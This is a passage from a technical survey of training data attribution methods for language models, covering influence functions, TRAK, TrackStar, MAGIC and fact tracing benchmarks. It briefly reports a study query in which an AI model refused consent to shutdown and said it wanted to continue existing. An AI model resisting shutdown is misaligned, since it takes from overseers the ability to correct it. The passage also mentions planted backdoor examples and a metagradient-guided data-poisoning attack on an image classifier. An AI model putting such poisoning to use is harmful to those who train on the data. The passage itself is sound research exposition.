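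Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are less fragile than earlier critics thought, because many uses, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require exact retraining. That seems right for debugging, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what a model would be like if it were retrained without one publisher's books. Ilyas and Engstrom differentiate through the training run, so they don't need to assume that it reached a minimum.

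### Ways to shrink the curvature matrix

The approximation that takes the least compute replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves a dot product of two gradients. This avoids computing or storing the curvature, but the gradients are still very large. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, calculate that the gradients of 10,000 examples for a 7-billion-parameter model would take up 140 terabytes.

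K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) keeps some of the curvature by assuming it has a simple structure. It ignores interactions between layers, so each layer has its own smaller matrix. Within a layer, the gradient of a weight is the product of the input to that weight and a gradient at the layer's output. K-FAC assumes these two quantities are independent, so the layer's curvature is the Kronecker product of one matrix for the inputs and another for the output gradients.

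For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 16 trillion entries. The two K-FAC matrices have 17 million entries in total, and inverting them takes about a billionth as much computation as inverting the full matrix.

EK-FAC corrects part of the error from assuming independence. K-FAC determines a set of directions in parameter space and estimates the curvature along each one by multiplying two averages. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along them from actual gradients. For example, a single weight might have an input of 2 and an output gradient of 0 on half of the tokens, and an input of 0 and an output gradient of 2 on the other half. The product of input and output gradient is always 0, so the true curvature is 0. K-FAC multiplies the average squares, 2 and 2, and gets 4, whereas EK-FAC measures 0. The correction adds one number per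 weight, or 21 million in the example layer.

TRAK, by Park and colleagues, compresses the gradients instead. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to produce a much shorter list of k numbers, which approximately preserves dot products. Stacking the short lists of all training examples gives a matrix Φ, and the k × k matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian. In the notation of *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the scores for a query are

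φ(query)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ Φᵀ Q

where φ(query) is the query's short list and Q scales down the scores of training examples the model already predicts with confidence. For a model with 300 million weights and k = 1,024, each list takes about 4 kilobytes, while a full gradient takes 1.2 gigabytes. The random matrix itself would occupy more than a terabyte, so the software generates it in blocks and never stores the whole. Larger values of k take more time, as the measurements in *Efficient Sketches for Training Data Attribution and Studying the Loss Landscape* (2024) show.

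Making k too small makes the ranking less accurate. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that projection multiplies an example's influence on itself by about k/d, where d is the number of parameters. The bound on its influence on an unrelated query shrinks only in proportion to √(k/d). If k/d is 1/100, the real effect falls to about a hundredth of its size while the bound on spurious effects falls only to a tenth, so influential examples can become hard to distinguish from unrelated ones.

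LoGra, the method from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), reduces the computation needed for the projection itself. A layer's gradient is built from inputs and output gradients, so LoGra can project each separately and combine the short results without forming the full gradient. In the example layer, reducing both to 64 numbers gives a compressed gradient of 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. In its conclusion, the paper describes LoGra's accuracy as competitive with that of more computationally intensive methods in tests that remove data. The method runs on models with billions of parameters and datasets with billions of tokens.

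The table compares the storage for that one layer of 4 million weights.

| Approximation | Curvature entries | Numbers per training gradient | Entries in the projection matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full matrix for the layer | 16 trillion | 4 million | none |
| Identity | none | 4 million | none |
| K-FAC | 17 million | 4 million | none |
| EK-FAC | 21 million | 4 million | none |
| Random projection to 4,096 numbers, as in TRAK | 17 million | 4,096 | 16 billion |
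| Separate projections, as in LoGra | 17 million | 4,096 | 320,000 |

TrackStar, from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), also projects gradients and stores them in an index. It estimates the curvature in one pass over the data, from how strongly the entries of the projected gradients vary together. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, this estimate includes the gradients of both the queries and the training examples. Inverting it therefore reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share, such as a common question format. TrackStar then scales every gradient to length one, which prevents a few examples with huge gradients from dominating the results but means that the scores no longer estimate the size of any effect.

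The TrackStar experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and the C4 web corpus, which has 365 million examples. TrackStar computed an exact score for each query against every candidate, and the total computation grew in proportion to the size of the model and of the dataset. An index storing 4,096 two-byte numbers per example would take about 3 terabytes, while full gradients for the 8-billion-parameter model would take nearly 6 million terabytes.

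### Influence functions on models with up to 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to large language models. It used EK-FAC on models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. The largest model to which influence functions had been applied before was a vision model with 300 million parameters.

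After EK-FAC reduced the compute needed for the inverse, the training gradients took the most compute. Calculating them for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining, and a naive search would repeat that for every query. The researchers tried keeping only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query, but this missed sequences related to it only in meaning. They preferred to compress the query gradients, which let them hold hundreds of queries in memory and score each training gradient against all of them at once. They scanned at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens this way.

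"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" checked its scores against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), because retraining would have taken too much compute. On small datasets and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC was as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster over several queries. Both did better than a plain dot product of gradients, whose top-ranked sequences had no noticeable connection to the query.

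An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the model's response by about 2.7. None of the eight plotted queries had a sequence that strong, and values above 0.1 were rare. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence. But no handful of sequences explained a response, which suggests that these responses weren't simply memorised.

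The most influential training text changed with model size. In one query, an AI assistant declined to consent to being shut down and said it would like to continue existing. The smallest model's most influential sequences shared words with the query, such as "continue" and "existing", but were about church history and Israeli politics. The largest model's included a science fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man struggling to survive in a desert. Grosse and colleagues found the same shift from shared words to shared themes in programming, mathematics and text in other languages.

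Despite this apparent sophistication, a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the response. Reversing the order reduced the influence to nearly zero.

Grosse and colleagues list several reasons to treat these findings about influence scores with caution. They didn't test how well the PBRF describes training, and they expect it to miss large reorganisations of a network. They analysed pretrained models, although many of the responses came from a larger, fine-tuned assistant. They also searched only part of the corpus and left out the attention layers' parameters. In *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025), leaving out a small language model's attention parameters lowered EK-FAC's accuracy score from 0.61 to 0.52. It cut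 scoring time by about a quarter, but the time to fit the curvature by only 2%.

### Does more accurate curvature give better scores?

*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more accurate Hessian helps even though networks violate the formula's assumptions. The experiments used networks that classified 8 × 8 images of digits and were small enough to use the exact Hessian. They measured the LDS with about 5,000 retrained models per setting. The exact Hessian scored highest or about equal highest, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix without interactions between layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC.

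The table shows how much each simplification contributed to the total drop in LDS from the exact Hessian to K-FAC for an eight-layer network. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Simplification | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss-Newton instead of the Hessian | 72% | 19% | 5% |
| No interactions between layers | 13% | 26% | 47% |
| Kronecker structure with measured curvature (EK-FAC) | −2% | 30% | 9% |
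| Curvature from products of averages (K-FAC) | 18% | 24% | 39% |

The abstract attributes most of the loss in influence quality to the last step, but that step accounts for less than half of the LDS loss in every reported setting. In most settings, it does cause the largest share of the error in the matrix itself. A larger error in the matrix doesn't always do more harm to the ranking. Early in training, replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton caused only 3.5% of the matrix error but most of the LDS loss.

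It is unclear how far these results extend to language models. Hong and colleagues tested no transformers, and the gap between the methods' scores narrowed as training converged. Sindlinger and colleagues compared K-FAC with EK-FAC on GPT-2-style models, using compressed gradients, and found that EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction didn't clearly help.

The choice of loss may matter as much as the curvature. The gradient of the usual loss contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token. A token predicted with probability 0.99 contributes a hundredth of what it would without that factor, even if it states the fact in question. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the factor by taking gradients of the log-odds. In a test with retraining, this improved TRAK, EK-FAC and the plain dot product, in one case by a factor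 of 4.9. Changing the gradients helped considerably even with the old curvature estimate.

### Training on the output instead

Because the Hessian is symmetric, influence can also be computed starting from the query. Multiplying the inverse Hessian by the query gradient gives a small training step on the query, and the dot product of this step with a training example's gradient predicts how the step changes the loss on that example. One can therefore estimate influence by training the model briefly on its own output and measuring how its loss on each training example changes.

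*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) presents DABGO, which makes two copies of the model and updates each for ten steps, one to make the output more likely and the other to make it less likely. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. The method still uses a rough estimate of curvature, because each step divides every parameter's gradient by that parameter's average squared gradient, which requires only one number per parameter.

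DABGO needs no gradients for the training examples, only two forward passes over them. It must repeat those passes for every query, whereas TrackStar can reuse its index, so DABGO suits a few queries on a modest corpus. Because DABGO takes the absolute value, its scores don't show whether an example made the output more or less likely.

Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models by taking one training step on the top-ranked examples and measuring the relative change in the output's probability. With ten examples from Wikipedia, the change was 78% for DABGO, 57% for the keyword search method BM25, and 9% for both TrackStar and random selection. They ran TrackStar without its query-specific correction, which may have weakened its result. The test also resembles DABGO's own procedure, since both measure the effect of a few training steps. Retraining without the top-ranked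 examples provides stronger evidence. Removing DABGO's choices raised the loss most in that test too, but it covered only four generated sentences.

### Using only the output layer

Ran and colleagues reduce the computation by using only the model's last layer, which turns the final internal vector h into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Their method, RISE, is unrelated to the RISE method for scoring context. At each position, the last layer's gradient is the product of h and a residual r, which is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the correct token's probability. For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, r is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). An ordinary inference pass gives both h and r, so the method doesn't need to compute gradients through the rest of the model.

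The dot product of two such gradients is the similarity of their residuals times the similarity of their internal vectors. Residuals match only when they involve the same tokens, so a paraphrase may score low. Ran and colleagues therefore add a second score that compares the residuals after converting them to the model's token embeddings, where words with related meanings lie close together. They keep only the residual's entries for the correct token and the 128 most likely tokens, about 0.24% of the vocabulary, which preserves 99.6% of its squared size. They then compress the result with random hashing. Their index is up to 112 times smaller than that of RapidIn, an earlier method that compresses gradients from the whole model, and their method runs on a model with 32 billion parameters.

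The argument for using only this layer is that its gradient is unusually large, with a squared norm up to 27.8 times the average layer's. But a large gradient doesn't imply a large influence if the curvature is also high, and readout sketching ignores curvature by replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix. Grosse and colleagues accounted for curvature and found that influence was spread about evenly over the layers they measured, with the more abstract connections in the middle layers. They warn that restricting the calculation to some layers can miss these connections.

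The tests of readout sketching don't resolve this. They involved finding planted backdoor examples, separating financial from medical text and selecting high-quality data. In all three, the relevant examples differ visibly from the rest. Continued training on the selected data improved the model, which supports using the method for data selection, but it doesn't show how an existing output would change if the top-ranked examples had been absent from training.

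## Differentiating through the training run

Influence functions assume that training has reached a minimum, which is rarely true of large networks. Training is a known sequence of updates, each with a formula that computes new parameters from the previous ones and the current batch of examples. Differentiating through these formulas shows how a small change in an example's weight affects the parameters from one update to the next, until training stops. This method doesn't require the model to have converged, and it doesn't require inverting a Hessian.

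### TracIn: adding up gradient products

In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the simplest version of training, an update on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on a query q falls by about

η × ∇L(q, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a dot product of 0.5, the query's loss falls by about 0.05. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which adds up these amounts over every update that used z. If an update used a batch of b examples, each example's product is divided by b. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, the estimates for single updates had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss.

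Apart from approximation error, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss during training. TracIn therefore divides this fall among the examples rather than predicting what would have happened without z. Garima and colleagues see this as an advantage when the data contains near copies, whose leave-one-out effects can be close to zero. But a high score doesn't imply a large leave-one-out effect, because later examples might have taught the model the same thing.

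Computing the sum exactly would require replaying the whole training run, so the practical version, TracInCP, uses a few saved checkpoints and treats every example as if the model had trained on it once at each. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that this may reduce accuracy, but *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that it also removes one source of noise. Two identical examples almost always get different TracIn scores because the model trained on them at different times, but they get the same TracInCP score. The choice of checkpoints also matters because gradients are tiny late in training. In the digit run, a single checkpoint from the middle matched the full TracIn scores better than the last checkpoint did.

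The main test involved changing 10% of the labels in the CIFAR-10 image collection and ranking the images by how much each influenced its own loss. The top fifth of TracInCP's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for influence functions. Both methods used only the network's last layer. The result is good evidence that TracInCP finds unusual examples, but it doesn't test how well TracInCP predicts the effect of removing examples from the training data.

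### SGD-influence: following the effect through later updates

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, had already worked out how later updates change the effect of a missing example. Imagine two training runs that are identical until step s, where the second run leaves z out of the batch. The second run skips z's part of the update, so its parameters now differ from the first run's by

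δ = (η/b) ∇L(z, θ)

At the next step, the two runs compute gradients at slightly different parameters. Those gradients differ by about Hδ, where H is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The difference between the runs therefore becomes δ − ηHδ, or (I − ηH)δ. Every later update multiplies it by another factor of this kind:

final difference ≈ (I − ηH at the last step) × … × (I − ηH at step s + 1) × δ

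The dot product of this difference with the query's gradient estimates the change in the query's loss.

If a model has one parameter, the learning rate is 0.1 and the curvature is 1, each factor is 0.9. Leaving out an example with a gradient of 2 shifts the parameter by 0.2 at first. Ten steps later the shift is 0.07, or 35% of the original, because training on the other examples has moved the parameter back. TracIn would still count the full 0.2. If the curvature were 0.01, each factor would be 0.999 and 99% of the shift would remain after ten steps.

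The same example shows how this approach relates to the influence function. Suppose z contributes a gradient g at every step and we leave it out of all of them. With a curvature of 1, the shifts add up to 0.1g × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …), which approaches g. The influence function gives the same result, since it divides g by the curvature. If training stops after ten steps, the total is only 0.65g. In the direction with a curvature of 0.01, ten steps produce a shift of about g, while the influence function gives 100g. Damping is meant to limit such errors. Following the updates avoids these errors because a short run can't move far in a flat direction.

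Carrying a separate difference forward for every example would take too long, so Hara and colleagues work backwards. They start with the query's gradient at the end of training and multiply it by (I − ηH) for each step they go back. At each step, they take its dot product with the gradient of each example in that batch. One backward pass scores the whole training set for one query. The pass never builds the Hessian, but it needs the parameters from every step.

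Hara and colleagues tested the method by retraining small models without each of 200 examples in turn. For logistic regression, the average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between estimated and true effects was 0.93 to 0.95, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for influence functions. For networks with two layers of eight units, it was 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.27 to 0.54. These networks were tiny and trained for only ten epochs, so the method may be less accurate for larger networks trained for longer. The linear formula only approximates the difference between two runs, and the error bound they prove for networks grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

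### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) presents SOURCE, a method that lies between influence functions and a full replay of training. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as stationary within each one. According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), it also assumes that the gradients and the Hessian are independent of each other. The long product of factors then simplifies to a matrix exponential, which SOURCE computes using EK-FAC. In the one-parameter example, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 becomes e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

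SOURCE doesn't assume convergence, and its advantage over other methods was clearest for networks that hadn't converged or had been trained in several stages. But it ignores the order of updates within a segment.

### Accounting for AdamW

Developers train most modern language models with AdamW, not plain SGD. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference matters. They distinguish three kinds of error. Config-level errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one, such as a different optimizer. Algorithm-level errors come from approximations, such as treating the effect of a removal as linear. System-level errors, which were small, come from rounding and from graphics processors that don't give exactly repeatable results.

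AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradients and of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second to get the step. Leaving out an example changes both averages, so it alters the size of later steps as well as their direction. The SGD formula doesn't account for this. Deng and colleagues propose AdamW-influence, which changes the gradient at the step where the example appears and tracks the effect on the parameters and both averages.

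To find the true effects, they left an example out of one update, reran the rest of training and measured the change in loss. The table gives the Spearman correlation between true and estimated effects at the highest and lowest learning rates they tried.

| Model and training data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
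| Simple network, handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

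Modelling the right optimizer helped in every case, but the learning rate often mattered as much. For Llama at the higher rate, even the corrected scores were only weakly related to the true values.

The remaining error comes mostly from estimating how the parameters shift. The formula uses the curvature along the original run, but the run without the example passes through slightly different parameters, where the curvature may differ. Suppose the curvature there is 1.1 instead of 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies the true shift by 0.89, but the formula uses 0.9, so the estimated shift is 12% too large after ten steps and three times the true shift after a hundred. With a learning rate of 0.01, it is only 1% too large after ten steps. A higher learning rate increases the error at each step, and a longer remaining run gives the errors more steps to accumulate.

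The experiments on handwritten digits fit this explanation. AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates when the batch was used near the end of training, but less accurately when it was used earlier. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the error for each example without retraining. The estimates had a correlation of between 0.83 and 0.89 with the true error, so a user could at least identify the least reliable scores.

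### MAGIC and the REPLAY backward pass

MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom, applies the same idea to any optimizer whose updates are differentiable. It treats the entire training run as one function from the example weights w to the query's loss and computes the exact derivative of that function. This derivative is a metagradient, a gradient taken through training. For plain SGD, it is the same quantity that Hara and colleagues estimate. The calculation has four steps:

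1. Train the model with every weight equal to 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state, which consists of the parameters and any running averages the optimizer keeps.
3. Go back through the updates, last one first. At each update, calculate how the weights of the examples in that batch affected the query's loss through that update. Then convert the gradient with respect to the state after the update into the gradient with respect to the state before it.
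4. Add up the contributions of each example over all the updates that used it.

The one-parameter model from earlier had three updates, on examples A, B and C, whose gradients were 3, −1 and 2. If the query's gradient at the end of training is 1, C's contribution is −0.1 × 2 × 1 = −0.2. One step back, the query's gradient becomes 0.9, so B's contribution is −0.1 × (−1) × 0.9 = 0.09. Another step back, it becomes 0.81, so A's contribution is −0.1 × 3 × 0.81 = −0.243. A negative contribution means more weight on the example would lower the query's loss. To predict the effect of removing several examples, MAGIC adds their contributions and reverses the sign, so removing A and C should raise the loss by 0.443.

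The backward pass needs the states in reverse order, and saving them all takes too much space. With AdamW, a model with a billion parameters has about 12 gigabytes of state at four bytes per number, so saving the states for 1,000 updates would take 12 terabytes. REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), saves only some of the states and recomputes the others. It divides the run into k segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then reruns the last segment from its saved state, divides it into k smaller segments, and repeats the process on the last of these until it has k consecutive states in memory. It takes the backward steps through these states, deletes them and moves to the preceding group.

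For T updates, REPLAY stores about k × logₖT states and runs the training steps 1 + logₖT times. With 1,000 updates and k = 10, it stores about 30 states and runs the steps four times. The reruns must reproduce the original states, so the data order and all other randomness have to stay fixed. In practice, computing a metagradient takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and each query needs a separate metagradient.

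### One model or the average of many

With the randomness fixed, the scores describe one specific model, not the average over retrainings. Ilyas and Engstrom call this single-model attribution. It avoids the error caused by random variation between retrainings, which no information about the data can remove. For example, if retraining without a certain book gives a query loss of 1.8, 2.0 or 2.2, depending on the random seed, a method that predicts the average will at best predict 2.0, which is wrong by 0.2 for two of the three seeds.

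A perfect single-model method could also produce the average, by repeating the calculation for many seeds, but an average doesn't show what happened with any one seed. Someone who wants to know whether a book affected a particular model's answer needs the single-model result. A developer deciding whether to include the book in the next model needs the average, since the next run will have a different seed. Single-model attribution requires a complete record of the original run, which outsiders seldom have.

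Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B on three instruction datasets and used MAGIC to predict the model's loss on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after retraining without 1% of the data. MAGIC achieved an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. This is the best evidence so far that attribution can predict the results of retraining a language model. But the experiment covered only fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and not pretraining, the source of most of the model's knowledge.

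MAGIC's LDS fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the data, up to 20%. The metagradient is the slope at the point where every weight is 1, so predictions become less reliable further from that point, as they did when removing numbers from a mean. The rate of decline depends on the task. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) found that MAGIC's LDS for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 with 1% of the data removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on short stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases.

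### Training has to be smooth

A slope is useful only if the output changes steadily with the training examples' weights. If lowering an example's weight by 1% raises the loss by 0.001, then lowering it by 2% should raise the loss by about 0.002. In ordinary training, the output often doesn't change this steadily. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, many of the metagradients were infinite.

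The metasmoothness score measures smoothness by comparing three models: one trained on the original data, one with a small random change to the data, and one with twice that change. For each parameter, it tests whether the second half of the change moves the parameter in the same direction as the first half. Values of 5.00, 5.02 and 5.04 count as agreement, but 5.00, 5.02 and 4.97 do not. The score averages this agreement over all parameters, giving more weight to those that moved further, and ranges from −1 to 1.

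Training an image classifier was smoother with a wider network, with normalisation layers before the nonlinear functions instead of after, and with a scaled-down final output. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones, and their metagradients were useful. Engstrom and colleagues followed metagradients to alter a small fraction of the CIFAR-10 training images, which lowered the trained model's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%.

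Ilyas and Engstrom suggest the simpler fix of training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point. The scores then leave out the data from those early steps. Either way, MAGIC's high LDS figures apply to training procedures that are smooth enough for it. MAGIC may not work on an existing model whose training wasn't smooth, and scores computed for a smoother replacement would describe a different model.

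### MAGE and SPELL: sharing backward passes among queries

Attributing 500 outputs with MAGIC takes 500 backward passes through training. Chen and colleagues reduce this number because differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from the sum of two queries' gradients returns the sum of their scores.

Suppose there are two training examples, and their scores are (2, 0) for query a and (1, 1) for query b. One backward pass on the sum returns (3, 1), which isn't enough to divide the total between the queries. A forward pass recovers some of the missing information by changing the weights of the training examples in the proportions 3 to 1 and computing how the final parameters respond. Multiplying that response by each query's gradient gives the dot product of that query's scores with (3, 1), which is 6 for a and 4 for b. The best estimates along this direction are then 6/10 × (3,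 1) = (1.8, 0.6) for a and 4/10 × (3, 1) = (1.2, 0.4) for b.

After one pass, the estimates for every query are multiples of the same list, so they rank the training examples in the same order or the reverse. Each further combination of queries lets the estimates differ more. MAGE chooses the combinations to minimise the total error across all scores, so it concentrates on queries with large scores. SPELL scales the queries to count equally, which suits the LDS because the LDS doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

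This choice matters because if one query's scores are ten times as large as another's, recovering only the first leaves a relative error of about 10%, but the predictions for the second query are useless. The table shows the results for 500 queries with only 50 backward passes. The LDS is measured for removing 1% of the data.

| Method | Images: relative error | Images: LDS | Stories: relative error | Stories: LDS |
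|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| SPELL | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Random combinations | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 50 of the queries, one at a time | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| MAGIC, with 500 passes | 0 | 0.91 | 0 | 0.99 or more |

SPELL is more accurate than the alternatives on the same limited budget, but with a tenth of the backward passes, it reaches less than 40% of MAGIC's LDS. With 100 passes, its LDS rises to 0.45 on images and 0.55 on stories. For only a few outputs, it is better to run MAGIC on each one.

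### Gunn's sketch: predicting deletions for queries not yet chosen

Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, addresses two limits of MAGIC. MAGIC needs the query before the backward pass starts, and it assumes that the effects of separate removals add up. Gunn's scheme does most of its computation before a query is chosen, and it accounts for interactions between examples.

Interactions are needed to predict the effect of removing duplicated data. For three interchangeable copies of a text, like the three identical passages in the opening section, the output is 1 − abc, where a, b and c are the fractions removed from each copy. The first derivatives are all zero when nothing has been removed, so only the third-order term abc predicts the effect of deleting all three copies.

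To estimate such terms, the scheme assigns a random number ψᵢ to each training example and multiplies that example's loss by 1 − zψᵢ, keeping z as a symbol. The scheme then trains the model using polynomials in z instead of ordinary numbers, so a parameter might end up as 0.7 + 0.2z − 0.05z². The coefficient of z² combines the effects of all pairs of examples, weighted by their random numbers. The scheme repeats this for many sets of random numbers and stores the resulting polynomials.

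To predict a deletion, it evaluates the query on each stored polynomial model, multiplies the coefficients by factors that depend on the random numbers of the deleted examples, and combines the results. Contributions from other examples tend to cancel. (As in the method for context that Liaw and colleagues based on this one, the random numbers have to be complex.)

Gunn proves that the scheme can reach any desired accuracy if training and the query together satisfy a stability condition similar to the one for context. The Euclidean norm of the order-r coefficients must shrink faster than any fixed exponential as r grows. Deleting d examples can multiply the order-r term by as much as d^(r/2), so slower shrinkage would leave high-order terms too large to ignore.

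The scheme's computation and storage grow as log(1/δ)/ε², ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, where ε is the error relative to a stability constant and δ is the probability of failure. The constants are large enough that, with the settings in the proof, an error of 10% with 99% confidence would take about 80,000 of these polynomial training runs.

The experiments used microgpt, a minimal language model, trained for 1,000 steps on one name at a time. Gunn estimated the sizes of the first 100 orders, and they shrank quickly enough. As with MAGIC, the training procedure had to be made smoother, for example by using a larger constant in the optimizer and a different activation function. Gunn then used 500 sets of random numbers to predict the model's loss on the name "max" after deleting all 18 names that contain an "x". Predictions that included second- and third-order terms were more accurate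 than the linear one, although the third-order prediction's accuracy was partly luck.

Retraining once without the 18 names would have taken far less computation, so the scheme is worthwhile only for making many predictions about the same model. Gunn describes the experiments as a proof of concept and did not measure how the stability constant changes with the size of the model or the training set. If the constant grows quickly with either, the error guarantee will be of little use for large models.

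## Whether top-ranked training examples are the ones responsible

The LDS tests whether scores predict a model's output after training examples are removed, but most people who use training data attribution never remove anything. They read the top-ranked examples and expect to find the text the model learned from. Checking that expectation requires a content test, which looks at whether the top-ranked examples contain what the model learned, such as a statement of the fact in its answer. A removal test instead deletes training examples, retrains the model and measures what changed.

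A method can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose 50 training documents state that a certain bridge opened in 1931, and the model gives that date when asked. Deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so a method that estimated leave-one-out effects perfectly would give each a score near zero. It might rank them below a page about another bridge that makes "1931" slightly more likely. It would then pass a removal test on single documents but fail the content test. A keyword search for the bridge's name would find all 50 documents and pass the content test. But it would return the same 50 even if the model had already learned the date elsewhere, and it would then fail the removal test because deleting them all would have no effect.

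### Fact tracing and keyword search

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first benchmark for the content test and named the task fact tracing. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences annotated with the facts they state. They kept only the facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. For each of these facts, a good method should rank the sentences that state it above the rest.

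The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, averaged over the queries. If the first correct sentence is at positions 1, 2 and 4 for three queries, the MRR is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58.

The study compared two model-based methods, TracIn and the similarity of the model's internal vectors, with BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s. BM25 adds up a weight for every word that the query and the document share, giving rare words more weight. It doesn't use the language model, yet it had the best mean reciprocal rank, at 0.78. The internal vectors reached 0.64, TracIn 0.62 and the two combined 0.68. The set-up favoured the model-based methods, which had to separate the correct sentences from only about 300 others, while BM25's score is for the whole collection.

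Akyürek and colleagues suspected two causes. First, the queries and the sentences contain the same names, which favors word matching. Second, mT5 was pretrained on Wikipedia, so it had already partly learned some of the facts before fine-tuning. When the loss on an example is low, the gradient is small too, which leaves TracIn little to measure. They called this second problem saturation.

A test using facts about 5,000 made-up entities, each with several names, such as "4-entity" and "IV-entity", avoided both problems. TracIn's MRR rose to 1.00, compared with 0.88 for BM25. Gradients can therefore identify the source of a fact if the model learned it only from the fine-tuning data and the list of candidates is short, but pretraining data seldom meets those conditions.

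Park and colleagues applied both kinds of test to the benchmark of real facts. TRAK found the annotated sentences more often than TracIn did, but less often than BM25. Yet deleting the sentences TRAK ranked highest and retraining lowered the model's accuracy on the facts more than deleting the annotated sentences did. Park and colleagues concluded that TRAK's weak retrieval result was probably due to a shortcoming of the benchmark, because the annotations mark the sentences that state a fact, which may not be the ones the model learned it from.

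### Influencing an answer without stating it

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* made the same comparison for an 8-billion-parameter model, using 5,415 facts such as which country Carleton College is in. Retraining a model of that size without the examples each method retrieved would take too much computation, so the paper measured the effect of adding an example instead. It trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved example and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the average change for each method's ten highest-ranked examples.

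| Method | Wikipedia sentences: MRR | Change in probability | C4 web pages: MRR | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko text embeddings | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |
| Sentences annotated as stating the fact | – | +0.52% | – | – |

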